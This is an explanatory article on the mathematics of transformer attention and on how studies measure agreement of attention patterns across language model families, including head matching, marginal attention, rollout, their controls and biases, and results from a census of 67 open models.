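# Stability of attention patterns across language model families, and what it shows about their internal mechanisms

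## What attention patterns are, and which models can be compared

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer keeps and updates a vector of numbers for each token, and attention is the operation that carries information from one token's vector to another's. Attention uses a table of weights, called the attention pattern, that sets how much each token draws on each earlier one.

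Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its attention patterns for any text. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss were trained separately, so a researcher can give them the same paragraph and see whether their patterns agree. It is much less clear whether agreement would mean that the models compute in the same way, which depends on what an attention pattern contains and leaves out.

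### One attention head, step by step

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that a transformer updates at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Take a text of $T$ tokens, and let the residual-stream vectors be the rows of a matrix $H$. The head multiplies $H$ by the first three matrices, which gives every position a query, a key and a value:

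$$Q = HW_Q, \qquad K = HW_K, \qquad V = HW_V$$

The query works like a search term and the key like a label on a file; the value is the content of the file. The head takes the dot product of each query with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query vector, and puts each row of scores through the softmax, a function that exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum:

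$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)$$

This is the formula of Vaswani and colleagues with the mask $M$ shown explicitly, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning. The mask is zero for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, so later tokens get a weight of exactly zero. $A$ is the attention pattern, and each of its rows is a probability distribution over the current and earlier tokens. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream.

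Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes the attention pattern less sharp. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used $d_k = 64$, so a typical score would have a magnitude of around 8 without the division, and a softmax over scores that far apart puts almost all the weight on a single token. They suspected that this makes the gradients too small for training to work well. Dividing by 8 brings the variance of the scores back to 1.

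A small example with invented numbers: the text is "The cat sat" and $d_k = 4$, so the head halves its scores. Suppose the query at "sat" has dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys of "The", "cat" and "sat". Halved, these are 0, 2 and 1; exponentiated, 1, 7.39 and 2.72; divided by their sum, 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Suppose also that the query at "cat" has dot products of 0 and 2 with the first two keys. The whole pattern is then:

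| Position that draws | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| sat | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The first row is the same for every text, because the first token can attend only to itself. If the values are (1, 0) for "The", (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat", the weighted average at "sat" is about (0.33, 0.91), and $W_O$ maps this two-dimensional vector to one the size of the residual stream.

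Vaswani and colleagues instead described the last step as joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is mathematically equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. Researchers can therefore study each head's contribution separately, but whether a trained model uses its heads as separate units has to be tested.

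### Where a head attends, and what it writes

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formula splits the head in two:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{H\,W_Q W_K^{\top}\,H^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,H\,W_V W_O$$

An attention head uses $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only to compute its pattern, and it uses $W_V$ and $W_O$ only outside that computation. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit. The query-key circuit determines which positions the head reads from, and the output-value circuit determines what it reads from them and writes to its output. For a given input, either circuit can change without the other.

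If the value of "cat" in the example were (0, 0), "sat" would still place two thirds of its attention on "cat", but the average would drop to (0.33, 0.24) and nothing in it would come from "cat". So a large attention weight does not prove that information moved. In real models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to their own position and whose output-value matrix has large negative eigenvalues, so the heads write roughly the negative of what they read. They suggest that such heads may delete information from the residual stream. A head with the same pattern but positive eigenvalues would reinforce that information.

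*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) corrects for part of this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that position. A token with a zero value vector therefore scores zero. However, length doesn't capture direction, so a head that copies would still get the same score as a head that erases.

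The split also holds only within one head. The output of a head in layer 3 becomes part of the input from which heads in layer 4 compute their queries and keys, so the output-value parts of early heads affect the attention patterns of later ones.

Despite these gaps, attention patterns are easier to compare across models than the other quantities inside a head. The residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate every vector in it, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. The seventeenth number in a Llama vector therefore has no counterpart in a Qwen vector. The rows and columns of an attention pattern stand for places in the text, which both models share, and rotation doesn't change the attention weights.

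### Open and closed models

Computing $A$ requires access to a model's weights, or at least to its intermediate results. Meta, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI have published weights for Llama, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. OpenAI and Google have not published weights for their closed GPT and Gemini models. They can measure attention patterns in these models internally, but people who use the models through a paid service receive only text.

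The broadest comparison used here, by Maiorca and colleagues, covers 67 models from 38 families, all of them public checkpoints with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters. They include both sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, six versions of Google's Gemma 2 and 3, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a range of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models along with its Qwen3 8B. The newest of these dates from August 2025.

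Researchers can use Gemma and gpt-oss to test whether attention patterns in models built at Google or OpenAI resemble those in models built elsewhere, but not to determine how Gemini or the closed GPT models distribute their attention. A closed model may have a different number of heads, a different mix of layers and different training, so applying results from the open models to it is extrapolation. Gemma and gpt-oss are also much less capable than the closed models, and well behind even the best open ones. *LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka, 2026), which collects the designs of open models, lists scores of 11.6 for gpt-oss-120b and 13.9 for Gemma 4 31B on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks. Xiaomi's open MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3.

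### Design differences that affect attention

The open models differ in ways that change what an attention pattern can look like. The figures in the table come from Raschka's gallery.

| Model | Layers | Layers that attend to the whole preceding text | Remaining layers | Vocabulary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, April 2025) | 48 | 12 | 36 chunked | not listed |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta, August 2026) | 52 | 13 | 39 sliding-window | 202,048 |
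| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | 62 | 16 | 46 sliding-window | 202,048 |
| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 36 | 36 | none | about 151,000 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba, August 2026) | 64 | 16 | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 248,320 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, March 2025) | 62 | 10 | 52 sliding-window | 262,144 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, April 2026) | 60 | 10 | 50 sliding-window | 262,144 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | 36 | 18 | 18 sliding-window | not listed |

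In a sliding-window layer, the mask also blocks tokens beyond a fixed distance back, which is 2,048 tokens in Muse Glimmer. A chunked layer limits attention to the current block of text. Both still have attention patterns, but with more entries forced to zero. Gated DeltaNet layers have no attention pattern because they are recurrent. They carry forward a running summary of the text and have no softmax over earlier positions. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8 27B are Gated DeltaNet layers, whereas every layer in Qwen3 4B, which is sixteen months older, has a full attention pattern. A 2025 finding about "Qwen attention" therefore covers only part of what a 2026 Qwen model does.

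All eight models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries, so attention patterns can differ within a group, and its own slice of the output matrix. Qwen3 8B has 8 sets of keys and values per layer, while Gemma 3 270M has only one, shared by all four heads in the layer.

That small Gemma has 18 layers and therefore 72 heads. Qwen2.5-0.5B, not quite twice its size, has 336 by Maiorca and colleagues' count. Their heads can't be paired one to one, which rules out the simplest comparison. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, are another obstacle. Two models with vocabularies of 151,000 and 262,000 entries will often cut the same sentence in different places, so their patterns will have different numbers of rows and columns.

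Newer designs make smaller changes to the formula itself. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product. Muse Glimmer multiplies the result of attention by a learned gate before applying $W_O$, so a head can have a sharp pattern but contribute very little. gpt-oss has a built-in mechanism for attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a large share of attention regardless of the text.

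Despite this variety, most models use one or more of a few attention designs. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 138 entries in the gallery, of which 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, 46 mix local with global layers, and 23 combine attention with DeltaNet or similar layers. Only 4 use the original 2017 design, in which every head has its own keys and values. A model can fall into several of these categories. Shared architecture could therefore explain any agreement between families, and comparing more families does not rule this out, because most of the additional models use the same components.

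### Strong and weak universality

Interpretability researchers use the term "universality" for the idea that separately trained models learn the same internal mechanisms. They usually compare circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out an identifiable task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the idea in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality is the claim that models trained in similar ways learn the same circuits. Weak universality is the claim that their circuits come from the same limited set, but which ones they learn varies between training runs.

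Telling the two apart requires a task for which the whole set is known in advance, and it isn't known for language. Chughtai and colleagues used group composition. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the collection. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called $S_5$. The network receives two elements $a$ and $b$ and must output the element $c$ that equals $a$ followed by $b$.

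The networks solved this by turning elements into matrices. The first step maps $a$ and $b$ to matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors composing elements. The second multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$. The third scores every candidate answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries, which is at its largest when $c$ is right. Addition on a clock with 113 hours is the easiest case to picture. Each number becomes a rotation, and the score for $c$ is

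$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which peaks at $c = a + b$. The whole number $k$ is free: any value from 1 to 56 gives a different set of rotations and a working circuit. Mathematicians call each such system of matrices a representation, and every finite group has a finite list of basic ones. That list is the known set from which networks can choose.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network, a transformer and a simpler one without attention, on seven groups, with four seeds (random starting points) for each. All the networks used the matrix method, which supports weak universality. But the representations they learned differed between seeds even with the same data and architecture, which is evidence against strong universality. The networks also learned some representations more often than others. In 50 further runs of the simpler network on $S_5$, the most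 common outcome was a pair of representations, typically "sign" and "standard". Some runs learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

They also checked that the networks relied on these circuits. In one $S_5$ network, two circuits of the same type differed greatly in importance. Deleting the "standard" part of the product $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while deleting the "sign" part raised it only to 0.0009.

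The paper studied tiny networks on a purely mathematical task and makes no claim about language models, but it is a useful precedent for comparing attention. The networks all used the same method but implemented it with different components, even though they had the same architecture and training data, whereas Llama and Gemma differ in both.

### Four claims about agreement

"These models have similar attention" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted as if it settled the others. In order of rising strength:

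1. The models attend to the same tokens. Add up the attention of all heads, and the same words in a text come out with large or small totals.
2. The models contain heads with the same patterns. Each has, for example, some head that attends to the token just before the present one.
3. Those heads write the same kind of information into the residual stream.
4. Removing those heads has the same effect on what the model can do.

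Two models can have equal attention totals without having matching heads. Suppose that at some position one head in model A puts all its weight on "cat" and another puts all of it on "sat", while in model B two heads each split their weight evenly between the words. The totals are identical, but no head in A resembles any head in B. Trained networks can also divide a computation among their heads in different ways. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several hidden factors evolve independently, so that the target computation is known exactly. Each factor needs its own update, but separate heads need not perform these updates, because the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution.

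Two heads can have the same attention pattern but write different content, because the query-key circuit determines where a head attends and the output-value circuit determines what it writes. For example, a head that copies the current token and a head that erases it can have the same pattern. Two heads that write the same thing may still differ in importance if, in one of the models, other heads do the same job or later layers don't use the result. Even closely matching attention patterns can't show whether two heads are equally important. Testing that requires ablation, which means removing or replacing a head's output and measuring the effect on the model's performance.

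## How attention is made comparable between different models

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 layers of 28 heads for Qwen2-7B, 42 layers of 16 for Gemma 2 9B, and 32 layers of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same paragraph therefore produces 784 attention patterns in Qwen, 672 in Gemma and 1,024 in Llama, one per head, and there is no list of which patterns correspond across models.

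Head numbers don't correspond between models, even between two training runs of the same architecture. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping head 3 and head 7 along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. Nothing in training pushes head 3 in one run towards the same function as head 3 in another.

The models' attention patterns differ in size because their tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Much of a raw pattern also has little to do with what the text says. The causal mask lets every position attend to the first token but only the last position attend to the last token, and many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink whatever the text. Raw patterns from two models can look alike for these reasons alone.

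Researchers work around these obstacles by averaging or discarding part of the pattern. Different methods discard different parts, so one study can report high agreement and another low agreement without either being wrong.

### Matching heads one to one

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compare training runs that differ only in random seed and look for each head's closest counterpart in every other run. They flatten each head's attention pattern into one long vector and measure the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. Because attention weights are never negative, the score ranges from 0, when the vectors have no overlap, to 1, when they are proportional.

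Let $A_i(p)$ be the flattened pattern of head $i$ on prompt $p$, and $B_j(p)$ the flattened pattern of head $j$ in the same layer of another run. Bali and colleagues average the similarity over a set $P$ of 100 prompts:

$$\bar{s}(i,j) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{A_i(p)\cdot B_j(p)}{\lVert A_i(p)\rVert\,\lVert B_j(p)\rVert}$$

They then take the best match in each of the other $N-1$ runs and average these best scores, which gives the stability of head $i$:

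$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\text{other runs}} \max_j\, \bar{s}(i,j)$$

Averaging over prompts before taking the maximum is sensible because a head then has to resemble its counterpart across the whole set, not just on one prompt. However, several heads can match the same head in another run. If one run has eight near-copies of a head that attends to the previous token, and another run has one such head and seven different ones, all eight copies will have a good match. When the second run's heads are matched against the first's, the seven different heads may have none.

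The method also requires attention patterns of equal size, so it works directly only for models that share a tokenizer. It is therefore better suited to comparing models trained from different random seeds than to comparing Llama with Gemma.

### How a sink inflates cosine similarity

Take a single row from each of two heads, and suppose that the heads spread their attention over four tokens like this:

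| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Head Y | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Outside the first token, the heads have little in common: X mostly attends to token 2 and Y to token 4. Their cosine similarity is nevertheless

$$\frac{0.8100 + 0.0008 + 0.0001 + 0.0008}{0.8166} = 0.994$$

Without the first token, the cosine similarity is 0.0017 / 0.0066, or 0.26. Cosine similarity multiplies matching entries, so large entries have a disproportionate effect. The first token holds 90% of the attention in each head but, when included, supplies 99.8% of the numerator.

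The configuration files of Bali and colleagues put a start-of-text marker before each prompt by default, and their formula does not remove the marker's column from the attention pattern. Two heads that both use the marker as an attention sink will therefore get a high similarity score, however they attend to the rest of the prompt.

Short prompts inflate the score too. Compare a head that always attends to the previous token with a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far. For a prompt of $T$ tokens their similarity works out as

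$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1T}{T}}$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. These heads do quite different things at both lengths. But in the first row of any pattern all the weight is on the first token, and in the next few rows there is little room to differ, so a short prompt consists mostly of rows in which heads have to agree. Bali and colleagues report that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall is probably just this arithmetic.

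### Marginal attention

Maiorca and colleagues don't match heads at all. They measure how much attention each token receives, which they call marginal attention. Write $A^{(h)}_{t,s}$ for the weight that position $t$ places on position $s$ in head $h$, and $v_s$ for the value vector at $s$. The marginal attention of head $h$ to token $s$ is

$$m^{(h)}_s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{(h)}_{t,s}\,\bigl\lVert v_s W_O^{(h)} \bigr\rVert$$

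The sum runs down one column of the pattern, so it gives the average attention that the token receives but not which positions attend to it. The second factor is the length of the vector that the head writes from that token. In the "cat sat" example from the previous section, the column averages are 0.45 for "The", 0.47 for "cat" and 0.08 for "sat". The value vectors have lengths 1, 1 and 1.41, so if $W_O$ leaves lengths unchanged, the marginal attention is 0.45, 0.47 and 0.11.

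Stacking these numbers for all heads gives a table with one row per head and one column per token. Let $Z$ be the sum of the whole table. Adding up the columns gives the per-token profile $a$, and adding up the rows gives the per-head profile $p$:

$$a_s = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_h m^{(h)}_s, \qquad p_h = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s m^{(h)}_s$$

Maiorca and colleagues average $p_h$ over many documents, but they keep a separate $a$ for each document, because it describes that document's tokens.

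Without the length factor, the per-token profile would still show where attention goes, but the per-head profile would be useless, because every row of an attention pattern sums to 1 and each head would get the same share. A per-head profile therefore describes how much each head writes, and high agreement between two such profiles doesn't mean that the heads attend to the same words. Maiorca and colleagues had stored only one value length per layer, so they used it for all heads in that layer. They checked this approximation against two exact quantities, the total written by each layer and the length of each head's output, and found the same overall picture.

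#### From tokens to characters

Per-token profiles from different models still have different lengths. Maiorca and colleagues solve this by giving each token's value to every character in it. Suppose one model treats "unhappy" as a single token with a value of 0.06, while another splits it into "un" with 0.01 and "happy" with 0.07. In the first model, all seven letters get 0.06. In the second, the letters of "un" get 0.01 and those of "happy" get 0.07. The profiles can then be compared character by character, though a twelve-letter token counts twelve times as much in the comparison as a comma.

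Maiorca and colleagues next remove the effect of position. A head that spread its attention evenly over three tokens, whatever the text, would give them average attention of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, because more positions can attend to the early ones. Two models with only such heads would agree perfectly. To prevent this, they convert the values to ranks, divide the document into 50 bins by relative position, and subtract the average for each bin. Their passages have a median length of about 4,800 characters, so a typical bin covers about a hundred characters, or roughly a sentence. The result shows whether a word receives more or less attention than is usual for its place in the document.

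Finally they compare the two models by Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on rankings. If $R_c$ and $Q_c$ are the ranks of character $c$ in the two models, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_c (R_c - \bar{R})(Q_c - \bar{Q})}{\sqrt{\sum_c (R_c - \bar{R})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c (Q_c - \bar{Q})^2}}$$

Ranks are much less sensitive to sinks. The token with the most attention has the same rank whether its share is 90% or 9%. For heads X and Y above, the Spearman correlation is 0.5 with the first token and −0.5 without it. The sink still raises the score, but it no longer makes a poor match look nearly perfect.

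### Attention rollout and its orders

A per-token profile counts single steps of attention, but information can also travel in several steps, for example from "cat" to "sat" in layer 3 and from "sat" to a later word in layer 10. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to estimate where that information ends up. The usual version averages the heads in each layer into one pattern $A^{(\ell)}$ and adds the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each token's vector forward unchanged. It then divides by two so that rows again sum to 1, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

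With two layers this can be done by hand:

$$\tfrac12\bigl(A^{(2)} + I\bigr)\cdot\tfrac12\bigl(A^{(1)} + I\bigr) = \tfrac14\bigl(I + A^{(1)} + A^{(2)} + A^{(2)}A^{(1)}\bigr)$$

Each of the four terms corresponds to a route through the model. Information can skip both attention layers, pass through only layer 1, only layer 2, or both. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) describes the same calculation as a graph, in which the weights along each path from an input token to an output position are multiplied and the products are added up.

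Liang and colleagues sort the routes by their number of attention steps and average within each group. They call the result order-level attention. In a model with $N$ layers, the order-$k$ map is

$$\hat{A}^{(k)} = \binom{N}{k}^{-1} \sum_{i_1 < \dots < i_k} A^{(i_k)} \cdots A^{(i_1)}$$

so the first-order map is simply the average of all layers' patterns. Take the "cat sat" pattern as layer 1, and suppose that in layer 2 "sat" attends only to "cat". The row for "sat" then splits up as follows:

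| Order | The | cat | sat | Share of the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.835 | 0.120 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.730 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Rollout | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.31 | |

In layer 2, "sat" does not attend to "The". But 0.27 of its second-order attention still goes to "The", because "sat" attends to "cat", which attended to "The" in layer 1.

#### Why the full rollout compares badly

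In a deep model, the low orders contribute very little to the rollout. Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B both have 28 layers and therefore $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, routes. Only 28 of these contain exactly one attention step, so the first-order map makes up about one ten-millionth of the rollout. Orders 10 to 18 make up 91% of it.

Sinks also do the most damage at high orders. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) treats the rollout as a Markov chain, a random walk from token to token. In a Llama or Qwen model the first token can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches it never leaves. If every later position gives half its attention to the first token, a walk of $k$ steps ends there with probability $1 - (1/2)^k$, which is 50% after one step and more than 99.99% after fourteen. This fits the maps that Liang and colleagues plotted. Rollouts of different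 texts looked nearly the same, with almost all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, while first-order maps of different texts were easy to tell apart.

The even split between attention and the residual stream is a convention. The *Equality condition* paper writes each factor more generally as $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha A$, where $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the original rollout and $\alpha = 1$ leaves out the residual stream. A smaller $\alpha$ shifts weight to the low orders, so different choices of $\alpha$ give different rollouts for the same model. Comparing one order at a time removes the need to choose $\alpha$.

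Neither version tracks everything that happens inside a model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that its rollout terms describe propagation through attention, not exactly how a model's hidden states change. Rollout leaves out the value and output matrices and the feed-forward blocks that follow attention in each layer. Liang and colleagues justify leaving out the feed-forward blocks because they process each token separately and move nothing between tokens. The Gated DeltaNet layers of hybrid models such as Qwen3.8 27B do move information between tokens, but rollout can't include them.

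#### Comparing the maps as images

To compare attention maps between models, Liang and colleagues treat them as images. They cut 1,000 sentences to their first 50 words. In each row of a map, they set any value more than three standard deviations above the row's mean to zero, which removes most sinks, and rescale the row to sum to 1. They then resize every map to 50 by 50 pixels, because different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If a row of 50 tokens has 90% of its weight on one token and the rest spread evenly, the cut-off is about 0.40, so the rule removes the sink. The same rule would delete a strong link between two meaningful words.

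Two tests measure how similar the attention maps are. The first trains an image classifier to recognise which of 1,000 sentences a map came from, using maps from four models in two families, then tests it on a model from a third family, for example training on Llama and Gemma and testing on Qwen. Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. The second takes a map from one model, ranks all 1,000 maps from another by a standard measure of image similarity, and counts how often the map of the same sentence ranks first. Both tests show whether two models' maps of a sentence resemble each other more than they resemble maps of other sentences, but not how close the resemblance is. A classifier can reach high accuracy from a few distinctive features even if the rest of the map differs.

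Order-level attention is related to marginal attention. If all layers have the same number of heads, averaging each column of a first-order map before removing outliers gives exactly the per-token profile without the length factor. The map also shows which positions the attention comes from, but like the per-token profile, it averages over all heads.

### Comparing heads by depth

Per-head profiles also differ in length between models. Maiorca and colleagues sort each model's heads by relative depth, group them into ten bins, and compute the Spearman correlation between the models' resulting ten numbers. Bali and colleagues use the same scale to locate layers, with layer $\ell$ of $L$ at relative depth $\ell/L$, so layer 5 of 8 is at 0.625.

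Matching layers by relative depth assumes that a layer a third of the way up a small model corresponds to one a third of the way up a large one. There is some support for this. When Bali and colleagues embedded the activations of heads from all their architectures in one plot, the heads clustered by relative depth.

Binning is coarse, however, so two models could have identical ten-bin profiles without a single matching head. The correlation is also noisy for any one pair, because Spearman correlations between two unrelated sets of ten numbers have a standard deviation of 0.33. A correlation of 0.4 for one pair is therefore very weak evidence of similarity, but an average of 0.4 over two thousand pairs is hard to attribute to chance.

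### Controls

Whether a correlation of 0.8 is high depends on how strongly unrelated profiles correlate and how strongly the most closely related models do.

As a lower baseline, Maiorca and colleagues compare each model's profile of one document with the other models' average profile of a different document. Generic features, such as a preference for early tokens or a typical spread of values, would be the same in both documents and would keep the score high. The score drops to 0.015, so the agreement they find on the same document depends on that document's content.

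This control wouldn't work for per-head profiles, which hardly change between documents, so Maiorca and colleagues instead shuffle the heads within each model before binning. Shuffling keeps the values but removes their connection with depth, and the average correlation over 2,211 pairs of models falls to zero. Any agreement between the unshuffled profiles therefore comes from the heads' positions in the models.

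Liang and colleagues also tested whether the architecture or their image processing produces the similarity by itself. They repeated the classifier experiment with source models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and again with source models whose layers they had put in the wrong order. Accuracy on the intact target model fell to between 0.2% and 1.6%, so the similarity depends on trained weights. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained models share a mechanism or only respond to the same regularities in text, because damaging the models destroys both the mechanism and the response.

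Models that differ only in seed are the natural reference for the upper end of the scale. Maiorca and colleagues used ten runs of Pythia-410M, a small model from the research group EleutherAI, and each run agrees with the average of the other nine at 0.942. Since models with the same architecture and data reach only 0.94, one shouldn't expect Llama and Gemma to reach 1. The figure depends on model size, and is only 0.781 for the 14-million-parameter Pythia. It can also be exceeded. A chat model and the base model it was tuned from agree more closely than two seeds do, because the chat model started from the base model's trained weights.

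The best-match scores of Bali and colleagues need their own lower reference point, and their paper provides something close to one by measuring how much each head resembles the other heads in its layer. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, any of them will match some head in another run, so a high stability score shows little about individual heads. They found that heads resemble their neighbours most in the early and late layers, which also have the highest stability.

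### Two sources of bias

Choosing the best match from a larger pool of heads raises the similarity score even when no heads truly correspond. Suppose similarities between unrelated heads are normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 8 independent candidates will then score 0.64 on average, the best of 64 will score 0.73, and the best of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B will score about 0.79. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers as well as within them, stability rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger pool. Best-match scores for models with different numbers of heads are therefore comparable only if the pools are the same size.

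Comparing a model with an average of other models also raises agreement, because averaging cancels out each model's peculiarities. Maiorca and colleagues report how the score grows with the number of models in the average, and a simple formula reproduces their figures almost exactly. Suppose that every profile consists of a common part plus an independent part of the model's own. If two single models correlate at $r$, then one model correlates with the average of $k$ others at

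$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With their value of 0.759 for $r$, the formula gives:

| Models in the average | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.843 | 0.845 |
| 10 | 0.857 | 0.858 |
| 20 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| 66 | 0.867 | 0.869 |

Maiorca and colleagues point out that the score levels off at about twenty models, so the size of their collection doesn't produce the headline figure of 0.867. They are right, but the averaging does account for the gap between 0.76 and 0.87, and both numbers describe the same amount of agreement.

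The average that a model is compared with can also include other models from its own family. In a smaller comparison of 16 models, most of them Pythia or Qwen2.5, agreement with the average of all the others was 0.861 using profiles without the length factor. It fell to 0.808 when Maiorca and colleagues left each model's own family out of the average. The figure for pairs of models from different families is the one to use for judging how closely a Llama and a Gemma agree.

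## Which tokens receive attention: how far model families agree

The claim that models attend to the same tokens is the weakest of the four claims about agreement and has the broadest evidence. In October 2026, Maiorca and colleagues published a census of 67 open models, computing each model's per-token profile for the same 850 documents. They took 50 documents from each of 17 parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text that includes philosophy papers, old books, chat logs, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament.

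The table gives the average Spearman correlations, after removing the effect of position.

| Comparison | One model with the average of the others | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| 67 models, same document | 0.867 | 0.761 |
| 67 models, different documents | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Ten seeds of Pythia-410M, same document | 0.942 | 0.900 |

If the values are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.761 means that two models from the census agree about 78% of the time on which of two randomly chosen characters in a document gets more attention for its place in the text. That is much closer to the agreement between two training runs of Pythia-410M, a small model, with different seeds (about 86%) than to the agreement expected between unrelated profiles (50%).

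The 95% intervals are narrow, at 0.867 ± 0.003 and 0.761 ± 0.005. They come from resampling the documents, so they indicate how much the averages would change with other texts of the same kinds, but not with other models.

### Related and unrelated models

An average over all pairs mixes close relatives with strangers. Maiorca and colleagues also grouped some of the pairs by what the two models share:

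| What the two models are | Pairs | Mean agreement | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model and its instruct version | 12 | 0.968 | 0.924 to 0.993 |
| A vision model and the text model inside it | 3 | 0.941 | 0.928 to 0.951 |
| Same family, different sizes | 22 | 0.889 | 0.807 to 0.945 |
| Same model, different seeds (Pythia only) | 225 | 0.821 | 0.628 to 0.933 |
| Same architecture, different labs | 28 | 0.788 | 0.693 to 0.896 |
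| Different labs, data and tokenizers | 85 | 0.755 | 0.547 to 0.868 |

An instruct version is a base model trained further to follow instructions. This training greatly changes a model's replies but hardly changes which tokens in a given text receive attention.

A pair made up of a Llama model and a Gemma model belongs in the last row. Excluding the Pythia seeds, which aren't part of the census, the classes cover only 150 of the 2,211 possible pairs. The average over all pairs, 0.761, is still close to the value in the last row, as expected when most pairs come from different families.

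In the last two rows, models with the same architecture agree only 0.033 more than models that differ in lab, data and tokenizer. This gap is smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.060 and 0.088, respectively). So design details such as the number of heads or how queries are normalised seem to matter little for which tokens receive attention. Features that nearly all 67 models share, especially softmax attention and training to predict the next token, could still affect it.

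#### The seed pairs

Oddly, two runs that differ only in their random seed agree less (0.821) than two models of different sizes from the same family (0.889). Maiorca and colleagues warn that these scores aren't directly comparable, because they scored the seed pairs on longer texts, with a median of 5,676 characters instead of about 4,785. It is hard to tell whether the longer texts raised or lowered the seed score, because the link between length and agreement varies with the kind of text.

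Model size probably matters more. The 225 pairs come from five sizes of Pythia, the smallest with only 14 million parameters, whereas the smallest model in the census has 270 million. Maiorca and colleagues report how well each run agrees with the average of the other nine runs of its size. The formula for averaging in the previous section, run backwards, turns this into an estimate for two single runs:

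| Pythia size (parameters) | One run with the average of nine others | Two runs, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.781 | 0.65 |
| 31 million | 0.867 | 0.78 |
| 70 million | 0.914 | 0.85 |
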